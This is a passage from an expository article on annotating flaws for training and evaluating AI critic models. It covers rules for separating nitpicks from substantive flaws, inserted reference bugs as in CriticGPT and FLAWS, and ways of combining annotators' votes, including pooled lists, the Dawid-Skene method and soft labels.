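Shen and colleagues did not record which of these reasons applied, but another of their results suggests the second. They used a Claude model to classify whether each issue required the behaviour that the failed test checked. The classification was yes for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, no for 32 and unclear for 14, and the other three had no failed test. Across all three models and effort settings, reviewers accepted the patch in 31% of reviews when the issue required the behaviour and in 65% when it did not. The 31% is based on only six patches, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

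Even the researchers' own labels depended on how they read the issues. After collecting the reviews, they rechecked all 90 labels against written rules and changed 11. They relabeled seven patches from wrong to correct because the failed test checked a detail that the issue never specified, such as the name of a helper function or the text of a message, and an eighth because the test was broken. They relabeled three from correct to wrong because the official fix handles an input that the patch does not.

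Two annotators who imagine different tasks can give the same flaw very different ratings. Adjusting for each annotator's cut-off wouldn't resolve their dispute, so the developer has to clarify the task first.

### A rule in four steps

The line between a substantive flaw and a nitpick is easier to apply if annotators answer the underlying questions one at a time:

1. Is the claim true? The annotator should give evidence, such as an input that makes the code fail or a sentence in the source that contradicts the summary. If the claim is false, the flaw is spurious and the other questions don't arise.
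2. Does it bear on what the user asked for? The annotator should point to words in the task, or to something that any user would take for granted. A complaint with neither is out of scope, which is worth recording separately because it may still matter to someone else.
3. What happens if nobody fixes it? The answer should name a specific consequence. "This could cause problems" is not enough.
4. Who does that affect, and in what circumstances?

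A flaw is substantive if it makes the output fail its purpose or mislead someone in circumstances that could realistically arise. A criticism is a nitpick if it is true and relevant but the flaw has only trivial consequences for everyone it affects.

Here is the rule applied to the three complaints about the "/safedir" function:

| Step | The startswith() check | The read-only mode | The error message |
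|---|---|---|---|
| True? | Yes, the function opens "/safedir_backup/keys.txt" | Yes, the caller cannot write to the file | Yes, the function prints the details of the failure |
| What the user asked for? | Yes, the task forbids access to files outside the directory | Unclear, because the task never mentions writing | Only indirectly, as part of keeping files private |
| If nobody fixes it? | Outsiders can read private files | The first attempt to write fails | Details such as a file path appear in the program's output |
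| Who does it affect? | Owners of files in similarly named directories | Callers who need to write | Depends on who can see the output |
| Result | Substantive | Undecided | Usually a nitpick |

The rule applies to individual complaints rather than to lines of code. The complaint that the function returns nothing after printing the error message is stronger than a complaint about the printed details, because the missing return value may make the caller's next step fail in a way that is hard to trace.

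Annotators may also have to split a complaint before they can judge it. CriticGPT's comment on the read-only mode correctly says that the function ignores uses that need to write to the file. It then warns against opening files "without a specific mode", but the code specifies one. Its comment on the error message ends with a warning about "undefined behavior or security risks", which fails the third step because it names no specific consequence.

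The rule still fails in several places. It doesn't settle whether the read-only mode is a flaw, because that depends on what the user wanted. It also gives different results for the error message depending on where the code runs. In a private script, the programmer is probably the only person who sees the message, but on a server that shows its output to strangers, the message could reveal which files exist.

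Annotators could disagree even about the first column. If no other directory has a name that begins with "safedir" and nobody can create symbolic links, the check exposes no files today, so a lenient annotator could say the flaw affects nobody. Most security reviewers would probably reject this, since someone could later create a directory with such a name and expose its files without changing the function. But the four questions set no threshold for how likely a harm has to be.

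A developer can fill some of these gaps with default assumptions, such as "assume that the code will run on a public server" or "don't require features that the task doesn't mention". Annotators would then agree more, but partly because the developer had made the decision for them. The defaults could still be wrong for a particular user.

For the read-only mode, I expect a conditional answer to work better, such as "substantive if the caller needs to write to the file". A critic trained on answers like this could learn to state the condition and let the user decide.

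Even when the rule doesn't settle a dispute, the answers at each step show where the annotators first disagreed. If they differ at the second step, the developer needs to clarify the task. If they differ only at the fourth, they may need to agree on who will use the output.

### What better guidelines can achieve

Rewriting guidelines can raise agreement quickly. In a pilot reported in *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2025), two annotators labelled 456 errors in three batches. They discussed their disagreements and updated the guidelines after each of the first two.

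| Judgement | Measure | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of error | alpha | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Passage to highlight | identical passages | 18% | 52% | 54% |
| Passage to highlight | span F1 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Whether to reject the item | alpha | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The improvement in error type is impressive because the annotators had 81 types to choose from. But both of them co-wrote the paper, so they knew the scheme unusually well. Each batch also contained different errors, and the later batches could have been easier. It is also unclear from the figures how much the written guidelines helped and how much the discussions did, since the two annotators may have learned each other's habits in those discussions without writing them down.

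The highlighting results are better evidence that the guidelines themselves helped. Coyne and colleagues substantially rewrote the highlighting section after the first batch, and the share of identical highlights nearly tripled in the next batch, while agreement on error type rose much less. The guidelines use examples that each show annotators how to handle a whole group of similar cases. In "We put down the fire", for instance, the mistake is in "down", but the annotator should highlight "put down" because the two words form one verb.

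A developer could write similar examples for nitpicks, especially for borderline flaws. The guidelines could say that an error message is a nitpick in a private script but substantive if the message shows a password to strangers. To test whether the guidelines work without the discussions, the developer could give them to a new annotator who took no part in writing them.

The pilot doesn't show how much this would help with nitpicks. The errors came from learners' texts that already had corrections, so the annotators mainly classified and explained known errors. They didn't have to search for errors or decide which ones were too small to report. Their most similar decision was whether to reject an item, and alpha for that was still only 0.65 in the last batch.

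### Whether to keep nitpicks in the data

The main argument for leaving nitpicks out is that they bury serious findings. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those who answered questions about the problems with AI review, 42% said that nitpicking comments occurred at least half the time, and 54% said that the AI missed important issues that often. In separate interviews, one developer said that the first versions of a review bot had been so noisy that people would ignore it.

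These answers don't show that the nitpicks caused anyone to miss a serious bug. Developers may also call a comment a nitpick because it annoyed them. Still, people will probably read the tenth comment less carefully if the first nine were trivial.

How much trouble nitpicks cause may also depend on who has to act on them. Some of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed felt freer to nitpick now that authors often use AI agents to respond to reviews. An agent can make ten small fixes without getting annoyed, although a person may still have to check them.

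On the other hand, two nearly perfect outputs may differ only in small errors. Suppose half of a model's outputs have a major flaw. If a developer picks two at random, there is a 25% chance that neither has one. If only 5% of a better model's outputs have a major flaw, that chance rises to 0.95², or about 90%. A dataset that recorded only major flaws would give the developer no way to rank most of those pairs. With the MQM weights, a translation with one minor error still scores better than one with four minor errors.

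This argument can work even if small errors count for little, but only if annotators record them fairly consistently, which is doubtful given how often they disagree about them. If one translation is marked with four minor errors and another with one only because a stricter annotator reviewed the first, the ranking is wrong.

Some datasets keep small flaws deliberately. For *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 80 software engineers checked review comments, most of them generated by AI models, on changes to popular open-source projects. Of the 1,505 comments they accepted, 709 concern code defects, 626 maintainability and readability, 117 performance and 53 security. One comment that some reviewers would surely call a nitpick suggests removing an empty function or explaining it in a code comment.

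The engineers judged whether each comment was correct and what kind of issue it raised, but not how much it mattered. The benchmark's recall score counts every accepted comment once, so an AI reviewer gets as much credit for noticing the empty function as for finding a security hole. Zhang and colleagues avoided disputes about the cut-off, but users of the dataset can't easily filter out the trivial comments.

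A better compromise is for annotators to record nitpicks and label them as such, because nobody can recover a flaw that they never wrote down. With the labels, the developer can leave nitpicks out of the critiques that a critic learns to imitate, or give them a small weight, and can change that decision later.

Developers also have some control over the number of nitpicks after training. McAleese and colleagues sampled 28 candidate critiques for each answer, added a bonus to each critique's reward-model score for every passage it commented on, and chose the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more nitpicks and fake problems. The researchers did not know which balance would help human reviewers most.

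The extra work for annotators matters because OpenAI's contractors already took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique. But a nitpick needs only a short note, which makes the rest of the data easier to interpret. If B had written "error message: nitpick" when reviewing the "/safedir" function, the developer could not have mistaken B's judgement for an omission like C's.

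## Giving annotators a known flaw to check against

Even with good guidelines, annotators have to search each output for flaws. A developer can make the task easier by telling them about one flaw in advance, called a reference flaw, and asking whether a critique reports it. Saunders and colleagues planted flaws in summaries to test how many of the flaws people would find. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues built most of CriticGPT's training data around bugs that contractors had deliberately inserted.

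### How OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs

The contractors started from Python code that ChatGPT had written. For each answer, they followed these steps:

1. Edit the code to insert one or more subtle bugs.
2. Describe each bug as if they had just found it in a code review.
3. Run a critic on the altered code and check that it misses each bug in at least one of three attempts.
4. Read four critiques of the altered code: three by models and one made from the contractor's own descriptions.
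5. Rate each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions.

OpenAI didn't strictly enforce the check against a critic, but the check still made the bugs noticeably subtler. The researchers also twice gave contractors a newer critic during the project, so much of the data contains bugs that an early version of CriticGPT sometimes missed.

The rating form had the questions described earlier about severe problems, nitpicks and fake problems, plus one about the reference bug: "Did this critique point out the particular problem described just above?" A rating of 1 meant the critique had definitely missed the bug, 4 meant the contractor was unsure, and 7 meant the critique had definitely pointed it out. Contractors who had inserted several bugs answered this question for each one.

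Suppose ChatGPT had written a safe version of the "/safedir" function, which resolves links with realpath() and compares directories with commonpath(). A contractor could replace commonpath() with startswith() and record that the function now opens "/safedir_backup/keys.txt". A critique that mentions similarly named directories would get a 7, and one that complains only about the error message would get a 1. But a critique that says "the path check may not be robust" could get almost any rating, because it's unclear whether its writer noticed this bug.

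McAleese and colleagues did not use ordinary answers alone, partly because many contain no severe bug, so critiques of them teach a critic little. When an answer does contain a bug, contractors may overlook it and so not notice that a critique missed it too. They may also struggle to check an obscure complaint, or prefer a critique for its style.

### Agreement with and without a reference

On code with inserted bugs, contractors agreed more about whether a critique had caught the reference bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. This makes sense because judging whether a critique is comprehensive requires knowing every severe problem in the code, and contractors have different thresholds for nitpicks.

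McAleese and colleagues also measured how often two contractors preferred the same critique overall. Agreement was low for ordinary ChatGPT code that had received a low rating, and clearly higher for code that had an inserted bug and came with a description of it.

The description may not explain all of this improvement, because the code was different too. Inserted bugs were more severe on average than natural ones, and choosing between two critiques is easier when only one reports an obvious, severe bug. A cleaner test would have two groups of contractors rate the same critiques of the same altered code, with only one group seeing the description.

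Ties also affect measured agreement, because the researchers picked a winner at random when a contractor gave two critiques the same overall rating. Suppose at least one of two contractors gives a tie on 40% of pairs, and they agree on 80% of the others. Measured agreement would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68%. Part of the low agreement on ordinary answers could therefore come from contractors seeing little difference between the critiques, rather than having opposite preferences.

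### Did better agreement produce a better critic?

To test whether inserting bugs helped, McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unaltered code. These critics did much worse, both on inserted bugs and on natural bugs that contractors had found earlier. The researchers suspect that contractors' lower agreement on unaltered code led to a worse reward model, which trained a worse critic.

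Noisy ratings can waste a lot of work. Suppose each contractor picks the better of two critiques 90% of the time. Two contractors whose mistakes are independent would agree on 82% of pairs. If each were right only 70% of the time, they would agree on 58%, and it would take a majority vote among nine such contractors to match the accuracy of one who is right 90% of the time.

But the experiment didn't isolate the effect of noise. Leaving out the altered code also removed many of the severe bugs, along with the contractors' own descriptions, which showed the reward model what a good critique looks like. Most of the training data came from altered code, so the remaining dataset may also have been much smaller. And these critics did so badly that the researchers used ratings from GPT-4 instead of paying for human ones.

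A direct test would keep the altered code and the critiques but hide the bug descriptions from the people rating the critiques. If a critic trained on those ratings did much worse, noisier ratings would be the likely reason. If it did about as well, the severe bugs themselves probably matter more than the descriptions, and a developer could skip the descriptions.

### Catching more bugs and making more false complaints

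A reference bug lets annotators check whether a critique missed a known flaw, but it doesn't help them judge the critique's other complaints. This is a problem because, as mentioned earlier, longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more false or trivial complaints.

Suppose each complaint has a 15% chance of identifying the reference bug and a 30% chance of being spurious, independently of the others:

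| Complaints in the critique | Catches the reference bug | Contains at least one spurious flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 51% |
| 5 | 56% | 83% |
| 10 | 80% | 97% |

A critic rewarded only for catching the reference bug would learn to write very long lists of problems. McAleese and colleagues instead trained the reward model to predict contractors' overall ratings, which were supposed to account for nitpicks and spurious flaws.

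Reinforcement learning on these ratings made CriticGPT's criticisms more often correct, but on natural bugs its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. The researchers then used their search over 28 candidate critiques to make the critiques more comprehensive. The search forces the critic to quote a passage from the code and comment on it. It generates four versions, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and extends each of these in four new ways. After three rounds, there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidates. The researchers tried four sizes of bonus for each quoted passage, and the chosen critiques averaged two to five passages.

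Contractors could improve on this trade-off by editing CriticGPT's critiques. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as the originals but contained fewer nitpicks and spurious flaws. Contractors working alone made even fewer false complaints, but they missed much more. When editing, contractors often removed comments and less often added them. This suggests that developers collecting training data could have a critic draft a long list of flaws and ask annotators to cut it, as long as the developers also check whether annotators defer to the critic.

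### Inserted bugs are different from natural ones

McAleese and colleagues compared the inserted bugs with natural bugs that contractors had caught in ChatGPT's code. The inserted bugs were harder to find and more severe. The comparison excluded every natural bug that the contractors had missed, so it doesn't show that natural bugs are generally easier to find.

The two groups also contained different types of error. One version of CriticGPT learned not to report types that were rare among the inserted bugs. Contractors probably insert bugs that are easy to think of and describe, such as a wrong comparison in one line. Real bugs can span many lines, but McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs that do.

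Skill at finding inserted bugs may therefore not carry over to harder natural ones. In a separate experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two ChatGPT solutions to a competition problem was correct. Help from an early critic made no significant difference. The researchers had sampled many solutions to get a correct one for each problem, but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique, so more attempts might have helped.

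*Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports a similar gap in AI reviews of research papers. Every system tested did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had inserted. Human raters found that some of the altered passages didn't flow naturally, which could give the contradictions away.

A developer can reduce this problem by mixing in confirmed natural flaws and counting how many flaws of each type the annotators insert. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert bugs, since these might look more like the mistakes models make.

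OpenAI's procedure also created a conflict of interest. Contractors rated their own descriptions alongside the models' critiques, and typically gave themselves higher ratings than independent contractors did, though they occasionally preferred a model's critique. Inflated ratings could teach the reward model to favour the contractors' style of writing. To avoid this, a second contractor can rate the critiques, using the first one's description as the reference. For its evaluations, OpenAI made sure that no contractors rated their own critiques.

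### Known errors in research papers

Research papers are harder to annotate than short programs because a reviewer usually can't run them. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) adapted the method by having language models insert the errors. For each paper accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, a model listed the main claims and edited the text to undermine one of them. It also had to explain the error and find every passage the edit made wrong.

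One of the papers studies reviewers who collude by bidding to review each other's submissions. In the original, a bid doubles the score used to match a reviewer to a submission. The model changed the formula so that a bid adds only 0.1. For a submission with a text similarity of 0.52, a bid originally raised the score from 0.26 to 0.52, but after the edit it raises it only to 0.36. The paper still reports that colluders got up to 30% of the submissions they wanted, which is hard to believe if bids have so little influence.

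As in the CriticGPT study, the researchers wanted errors that were hard to find. They discarded an error if the model that inserted it judged it too easy to find, or found it when reading the altered paper afresh. GPT-5 produced 9,154 errors, of which only 7% passed these filters. The final dataset has 713 papers, each with one error inserted by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Xi and colleagues then asked five models to quote the passages with the most serious errors. For a sample of 29 papers, two machine-learning researchers independently judged whether each model had found the inserted error:

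| Model that inserted the error | Both say found | Both say not found | Disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 86 | 18 | 145 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 104 | 14 | 140 |
| Both | 63 | 190 | 32 | 285 |

The two annotators disagreed on 32 of 285 judgements, or 11%, even though they knew exactly what the error was. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73. Positive agreement was 2 × 63 / (2 × 63 + 32) = 0.80, so when one annotator said that a model had found the error, there was an 80% chance that the other agreed. This is good agreement for research papers.

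Part of the difficulty may be that a reviewer can find the right passage without understanding the error. In the collusion paper, Grok 4 quoted seven passages, and the sixth contained the altered formula. The automatic scoring counted this as a success because the words matched closely enough, although a language model judge had rejected the match. A reviewer could quote the same passage over a different concern, such as the choice of conference the formula came from. For training a critic, it is safer to ask annotators separately whether a critique points to the right passage and whether it gives the right reason.

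The automatic scoring agreed closely with the annotators, with an alpha of 0.93. But Xi and colleagues calculated alpha only from the 253 judgements on which the annotators agreed with each other. Leaving out the 32 disputed cases makes alpha higher than it would be across the whole sample.

### Is the reference really a flaw?

A reference flaw is useful only if it is real. In a larger sample from *FLAWS*, the annotators judged 53 of Gemini's 59 errors and 57 of GPT-5's 59 to be valid. The others mostly restated an assumption or pointed out a limitation that the paper already had. A critic rewarded for reporting these would learn to make spurious complaints.

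Filtering for difficulty can raise the share of invalid references, because a model can't find an error that doesn't exist. Suppose a model makes 1,000 edits, of which 30 are harmless. If a filter removes 80% of the real errors and none of the harmless edits, 194 real errors and 30 harmless edits remain, and the share of invalid references rises from 3% to 13%. Harsher filtering doesn't always lead to more invalid references. In *FLAWS*, GPT-5's errors were filtered more harshly than Gemini's but were still valid more often. Even so, people should check the references after filtering, not only before.

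In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on descriptions of machine-learning experiments. A model inserted one methodological flaw into each description, typically by changing about 2% of the text. The researchers estimate from a human check of a sample that 86% of the final items are valid (95% interval, 81% to 91%).

Another problem is that an original experiment may have flaws of its own, so a critic could report a real flaw and still miss the inserted one. Ebadian and colleagues avoided this by showing both versions and asking which is sounder. Because the two are nearly identical, the original doesn't have to be perfect as long as the altered one is worse. The drawback is that a flaw is easier to find when the two versions can be compared, and a critic won't normally have a second version.

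Flaws can also be confirmed without pointing them out to the annotator. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of correct and flawed solutions. For one, GPT-4 inserted bugs into competition programs, and the researchers kept a bug only if the altered program failed the competition's tests. Two programmers judged whether each program worked, without being told the answer. They had to supply either an input that made the program fail or four that it handled correctly. They agreed on 96.6% of programs, with a kappa of 0.93.

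Experts agreed much less about arguments that AI models had written. Kappa for whether a sentence had a flaw was 0.66 for arguments about Lojban (a constructed language), 0.58 for surgery, and between 0.51 and 0.53 for law. No tests were available to check these sentences for flaws, and the experts also had to judge whether a sentence was true but misleading.

The programmers also reviewed written explanations of why each program was right or wrong. They had agreed almost perfectly about whether the programs worked, but they agreed far less about what was wrong with the explanations. When an explanation reached the right verdict through bad reasoning, usually only one programmer reported a flaw, and the two programmers' criticisms matched just 26% of the time. A test confirms that a bug exists, but it doesn't provide a standard for judging every critique of the bug.

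The location of an inserted flaw can also be ambiguous. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to write deceptive solutions to science questions with one clear "first error". A language model shown the correct and deceptive solutions together chose the same first error as the expert only 74% of the time. The model may have made mistakes, but the researchers point out that a deceptive solution can contain misleading statements that are technically true, and reasonable people may disagree about whether these count as errors.

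### Measuring false complaints with clean copies

Annotators who know that every output has a flaw will expect to find one. In another dataset from Recchia and colleagues, doctors reviewed an AI model's answers to medical questions. Partway through, the researchers told them that the model got only 20% of these questions right. One doctor's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, while the other doctors' barely changed. The questions had changed too, so the warning may not fully explain the drop. Still, it is sensible to mix in unaltered outputs without telling annotators which they are.

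Unaltered outputs also help measure how often annotators report flaws that don't exist. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test with 100 errors planted in psychology papers, acknowledges that planted errors show only what a reviewer catches or misses. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) therefore had AI systems review a clean copy of each paper as well as three altered ones. They inserted 357 errors into 30 papers. The best system on astrophysics papers found 71% of the errors, and the best on machine-learning papers found 81%. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints checked on clean copies were false.

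A "clean" copy can still contain the original researchers' mistakes, so someone has to check each complaint about it. Zubeldia and colleagues checked complaints with language models, computer algebra and short programs, and allowed a verdict of "ambiguous". Without a reference flaw, the checker faces the same difficult judgement as annotators of ordinary outputs.

Each error in the altered copies was also labelled subtle, clear or blatant. For example, a subtle numerical error changes the second decimal place, while a blatant one makes percentages add up to more than 100. These levels partly describe how easy an error is to notice, and one type of "subtle" error is a typo, which most annotators would call a nitpick. A developer who needs severity labels should still ask what harm the inserted flaw does, even though using the levels would seem to avoid disagreement.

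### Letting a program check the complaint

For code, a developer can sometimes remove the annotator from the final judgement. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a collection of 7,358 small bugs, such as a changed comparison or an off-by-one index. Hidden tests had confirmed every bug, and the researchers trained a model on about 5,500 of them. The model either labels a program correct or gives an input meant to make it fail. Software then runs the program and a correct version on that input and compares the results.

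The rewards make the trade-off between missed bugs and false complaints explicit. Calling any program correct earns 0.3, even if it has a bug. A valid failing input earns *r*, and an invalid one earns nothing. If the model's input has a probability *p* of being valid, submitting it earns *pr* on average, so reporting a bug has the higher expected reward only when *p* is greater than 0.3/*r*. The model should therefore report a bug only when it is more than 30% sure that its input is valid if *r* = 1, or more than 60% sure if *r* = 0.5.

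Annotators don't disagree under this method, but the rule for a valid input still reflects a decision about what counts as a flaw. *Honesty Is a Race* requires the correct program to run on the input without an error. The path "/safedir_backup/keys.txt" would therefore earn nothing, because a correct version of the "/safedir" function raises an error when asked for that file.

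## Majority votes, pooled lists and soft labels as training targets

Programs cannot check most critiques, so developers often have several annotators review the same output and must then combine the reviews into one training target for the critic. The obvious method is to keep whatever most annotators agree on. This works for a yes-or-no question that everyone has considered, but badly for lists of flaws, because an annotator who leaves out a flaw may not have noticed it.

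### Voting on a list of flaws

Suppose an output has 10 real flaws and 20 features that look like flaws but aren't. Three annotators review it separately. Each has a 40% chance of marking any given real flaw and a 5% chance of marking any given non-flaw, so the average list has 4 real flaws and 1 false one.

A majority vote keeps a complaint if at least two of the three annotators made it. For a real flaw, the probability of this is

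3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

so the vote keeps about 3.5 of the 10. The same calculation for non-flaws gives 0.007, or about 0.1 of the 20. The vote gets rid of nearly all the spurious flaws, but it also leaves fewer real flaws than one annotator finds alone.

Adding annotators makes this worse. A majority vote among five annotators keeps 3.2 real flaws on average, and a vote among nine keeps 2.7. When each annotator is more likely to miss a flaw than to mark it, a larger panel's majority vote is more likely to miss it.

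The opposite method is to pool the lists and keep every complaint. The probability that at least one annotator marks a given real flaw is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, and for a given non-flaw it is 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143. The pooled list therefore has about 7.8 real flaws and 2.9 spurious ones.

The developer can then show the pooled list to three voters, who accept or reject each complaint. Suppose each voter accepts a real flaw with probability 0.9 and a spurious one with probability 0.2. A majority accepts 97% of the real flaws and 10% of the spurious ones, which leaves about 7.6 real flaws and 0.3 spurious ones.

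| Method | Real flaws kept | Spurious flaws kept | Share of the list that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator's list | 4.0 | 1.0 | 80% |
| Majority of three lists | 3.5 | 0.1 | 96% |
| Pooled list | 7.8 | 2.9 | 73% |
| Pooled list, then three voters | 7.6 | 0.3 | 96% |

Voting works much better on the pooled list because every voter has seen each complaint. A vote against a complaint is a judgement, whereas leaving it off an original list could be an oversight. The extra step requires about 32 short judgements for this output, three for each of the 11 or so complaints.

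An acceptance rate of 0.2 for spurious flaws is plausible, because Riley and colleagues' translators kept 13% to 25% of planted false errors. The rate of 0.9 for real flaws is more of a guess, and it would be too high for a flaw that takes specialist knowledge to recognise.

### What breaks the calculation

These figures assume that annotators find real flaws independently, so that one annotator finding a flaw doesn't make another more likely to find it. This is unrealistic because some flaws are easier to find than others.

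Suppose 5 of the 10 flaws are obvious and 5 are well hidden, and each annotator has a 0.75 probability of marking each obvious flaw and a 0.05 probability of marking each hidden one. Each annotator still finds 4 flaws on average. A majority vote now keeps 4.3 real flaws instead of 3.5, and the pooled list has only 5.6 instead of 7.8, because the annotators mostly find the same ones. Pooling still finds more real flaws, but its advantage is much smaller than it would be if every flaw were equally easy to find.

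Voters can also share mistakes. If one spurious complaint in five convinces every voter and the others convince none, each voter still accepts 20% of spurious complaints, but the majority does too, so the vote leaves 0.6 spurious flaws instead of 0.3. Shared mistakes can also remove real flaws, for example when all the voters trust the same misleading help page.

It helps to choose voters with different backgrounds and to hide from them who made each complaint and how many people made it. Otherwise the voters may follow the first annotators.

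### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the annotators' reliability and the right answers together. For votes on a pooled list, it works like this:

1. Guess which complaints are real, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat that guess as true, and estimate how often each annotator accepts real flaws and how often each accepts spurious ones.
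3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each complaint is real.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 can give a very different answer from a majority vote. In the example with 10 real flaws, suppose we already know that each annotator marks 40% of real flaws and 5% of non-flaws. If only one of the three annotators marks something, the odds that it is a real flaw are

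(10 × 0.4 × 0.6²) : (20 × 0.05 × 0.95²) = 1.44 : 0.90

which is a probability of 61%. A complaint that two out of three annotators didn't make is therefore more likely to be right than wrong. With two marks the probability is 95%, and with three it is over 99%.

The method can also mistake a careful minority for noise. Suppose A, B and C vote on 100 complaints, of which 40 are real. C judges all of them correctly. A and B reject all 60 spurious complaints but accept only half of the real ones. The result depends on whether A and B fail to recognise the same flaws:

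| Who accepts the complaint | A and B miss flaws independently | A and B miss the same flaws |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 10 | 20 |
| A and C | 10 | 0 |
| B and C | 10 | 0 |
| C alone | 10 | 20 |
| Nobody | 60 | 60 |

If A and B miss flaws independently, the method first treats C's 10 lone votes as mistakes. But A and B often disagree, and when they do, C sides with whichever of them accepts the complaint. This is evidence that A and B each miss flaws, so the method gradually raises the probability that C's lone votes are correct and eventually accepts all of them.

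If A and B miss the same flaws, they never contradict each other. The method then estimates that they are always right and that C wrongly accepts 20 of 80 spurious complaints, a false-alarm rate of 25%. As a result, it rejects half of the real flaws. More rounds of calculation don't help, because this explanation fits the votes perfectly. The method assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently, which isn't true of A and B.

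Real annotators can form such groups. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, had five people look for arguments in tweets that left a premise or conclusion unstated. Three of them agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 and 0.75 on the two batches they annotated together. Alpha was only 0.22 and 0.28 on two batches that one of the three annotated with the other two people. The Dawid–Skene method would tend to rate the trio as reliable. The trio may well have been reliable, but they could also have shared a reading of the guidelines that the others did not.

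A developer can protect a careful minority by including complaints with known answers and estimating each annotator's reliability from those. The known flaws have to include well-hidden ones, or A and B will pass the test. A single reliability rate for each annotator can also mislead, since someone who is excellent on security may be careless about performance.

### Training on the share of votes

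A soft label keeps the shares of the vote. If two annotators out of three say that an output has a flaw, the majority label is "flaw" and the soft label is 0.67 flaw and 0.33 no flaw. With *s* for the share who say "flaw" and *p* for the model's predicted probability of a flaw, the usual training loss is cross-entropy:

L = −[*s* log *p* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*)]

A majority label sets *s* to 1 or 0, so one of the two terms disappears. For the 2-to-1 vote, using natural logarithms, the loss is:

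| Model's probability of a flaw | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.03 |

When two of three annotators choose the same label, training on the majority label pushes the model's probability for that label as close to 1 as possible. With a soft label, the loss is lowest at 0.67 and much higher at 0.95. Training on the soft label has the same effect as keeping the three annotators' labels separate and averaging the ordinary loss over them.

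Three votes are a crude estimate of what annotators in general would say. If 90% of qualified people would call something a flaw, a panel of three would split 2 to 1 in favour about 24% of the time. If only 50% would, that split would occur about 38% of the time. Some of this noise averages out over many similar outputs, but a soft label of 0.67 is weak evidence about any one of them.

A soft label also doesn't distinguish between reasons for disagreeing. In the three invented reviews of the "/safedir" function, A and B listed the startswith() check, and A and C listed the error message, so both complaints get a soft label of 0.67. But C left out the check by mistake, whereas B left out the error message because B considered it a nitpick. Training on 0.67 would teach the critic to be unsure about a security hole that nobody disputes.

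A developer can avoid this by calculating soft labels from votes on the pooled list. Once C has seen the path that gets through, the label for startswith() becomes 1. The label for the error message stays at 0.67 if the question is whether it belongs on the list.

### Scoring hallucinations against both kinds of label

Mu-SHROOM, a competition at SemEval 2025, scored systems against both majority and soft labels. Participants had to mark hallucinations, or unsupported content, in answers that language models wrote in 14 languages. ODESIA's *mu shroom 2025 es* (2025), a catalogue entry for the dataset, lists labels for individual characters along with annotator IDs. The raw annotations are public, so other researchers can combine the marks differently.

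According to the organisers' task page for SemEval-2025 Task 3, the soft score compares a system's probability for each character with the share of annotators who marked that character. Participants described the soft labels in different ways. Huang, He and colleagues (2025) wrote in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* that a passage has a soft label if at least one annotator marked it and a hard label if more than half did. Liu and Chen (2025), in *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, described a soft label as each token's probability of belonging to a hallucination.

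The hard score is intersection over union, the number of characters that both the system and the reference marked divided by the number that either marked. Liu and Chen give the example of an answer that wrongly awards a gold medallist "a silver medal". If two annotators mark "silver" and a third marks the whole phrase, the hard label covers only the 6 characters of "silver". A system that marks all 14 characters of the phrase then scores 6/14 = 0.43, although it found the same error as all three annotators. The soft label still gives the rest of the phrase a value of 0.33.

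The soft score is a rank correlation, so it depends on the order of the probabilities, not their size. A system that gave "silver" 0.2, the rest of the phrase 0.1 and everything else 0 would score perfectly. A good soft score is therefore not evidence that a system's probabilities are accurate. The organisers ranked participants by the hard score and used the soft score only to break ties.

Systems can rank differently on the two scores. Huang and colleagues combined five of their systems by treating each as an annotator and taking the share of systems that marked a passage as that passage's probability. Compared with their best single systems, this raised the soft score by an average of 5% across languages and lowered the hard score by about the same amount.

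Some of the disagreement in the data probably came from the instructions. The definition of hallucination given to annotators included any answer "more specific than it should be", given the reference text. Liu and Chen object that this describes excessive detail rather than falsehood, and that people will differ over how much detail is right. They also found that annotators of the Chinese data marked symbols such as "%" in some places but not others. A baseline that marked every word as a hallucination came 7th out of 26 on Chinese.

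When Huang and colleagues labelled the English validation set themselves, their average hard score against the official labels was 0.43, compared with 0.57 for their best system. They suspect that they lacked the exact reference texts and worked from different guidelines. If so, the soft labels partly measure how one group of annotators interpreted one set of instructions.

### Is disagreement error or information?

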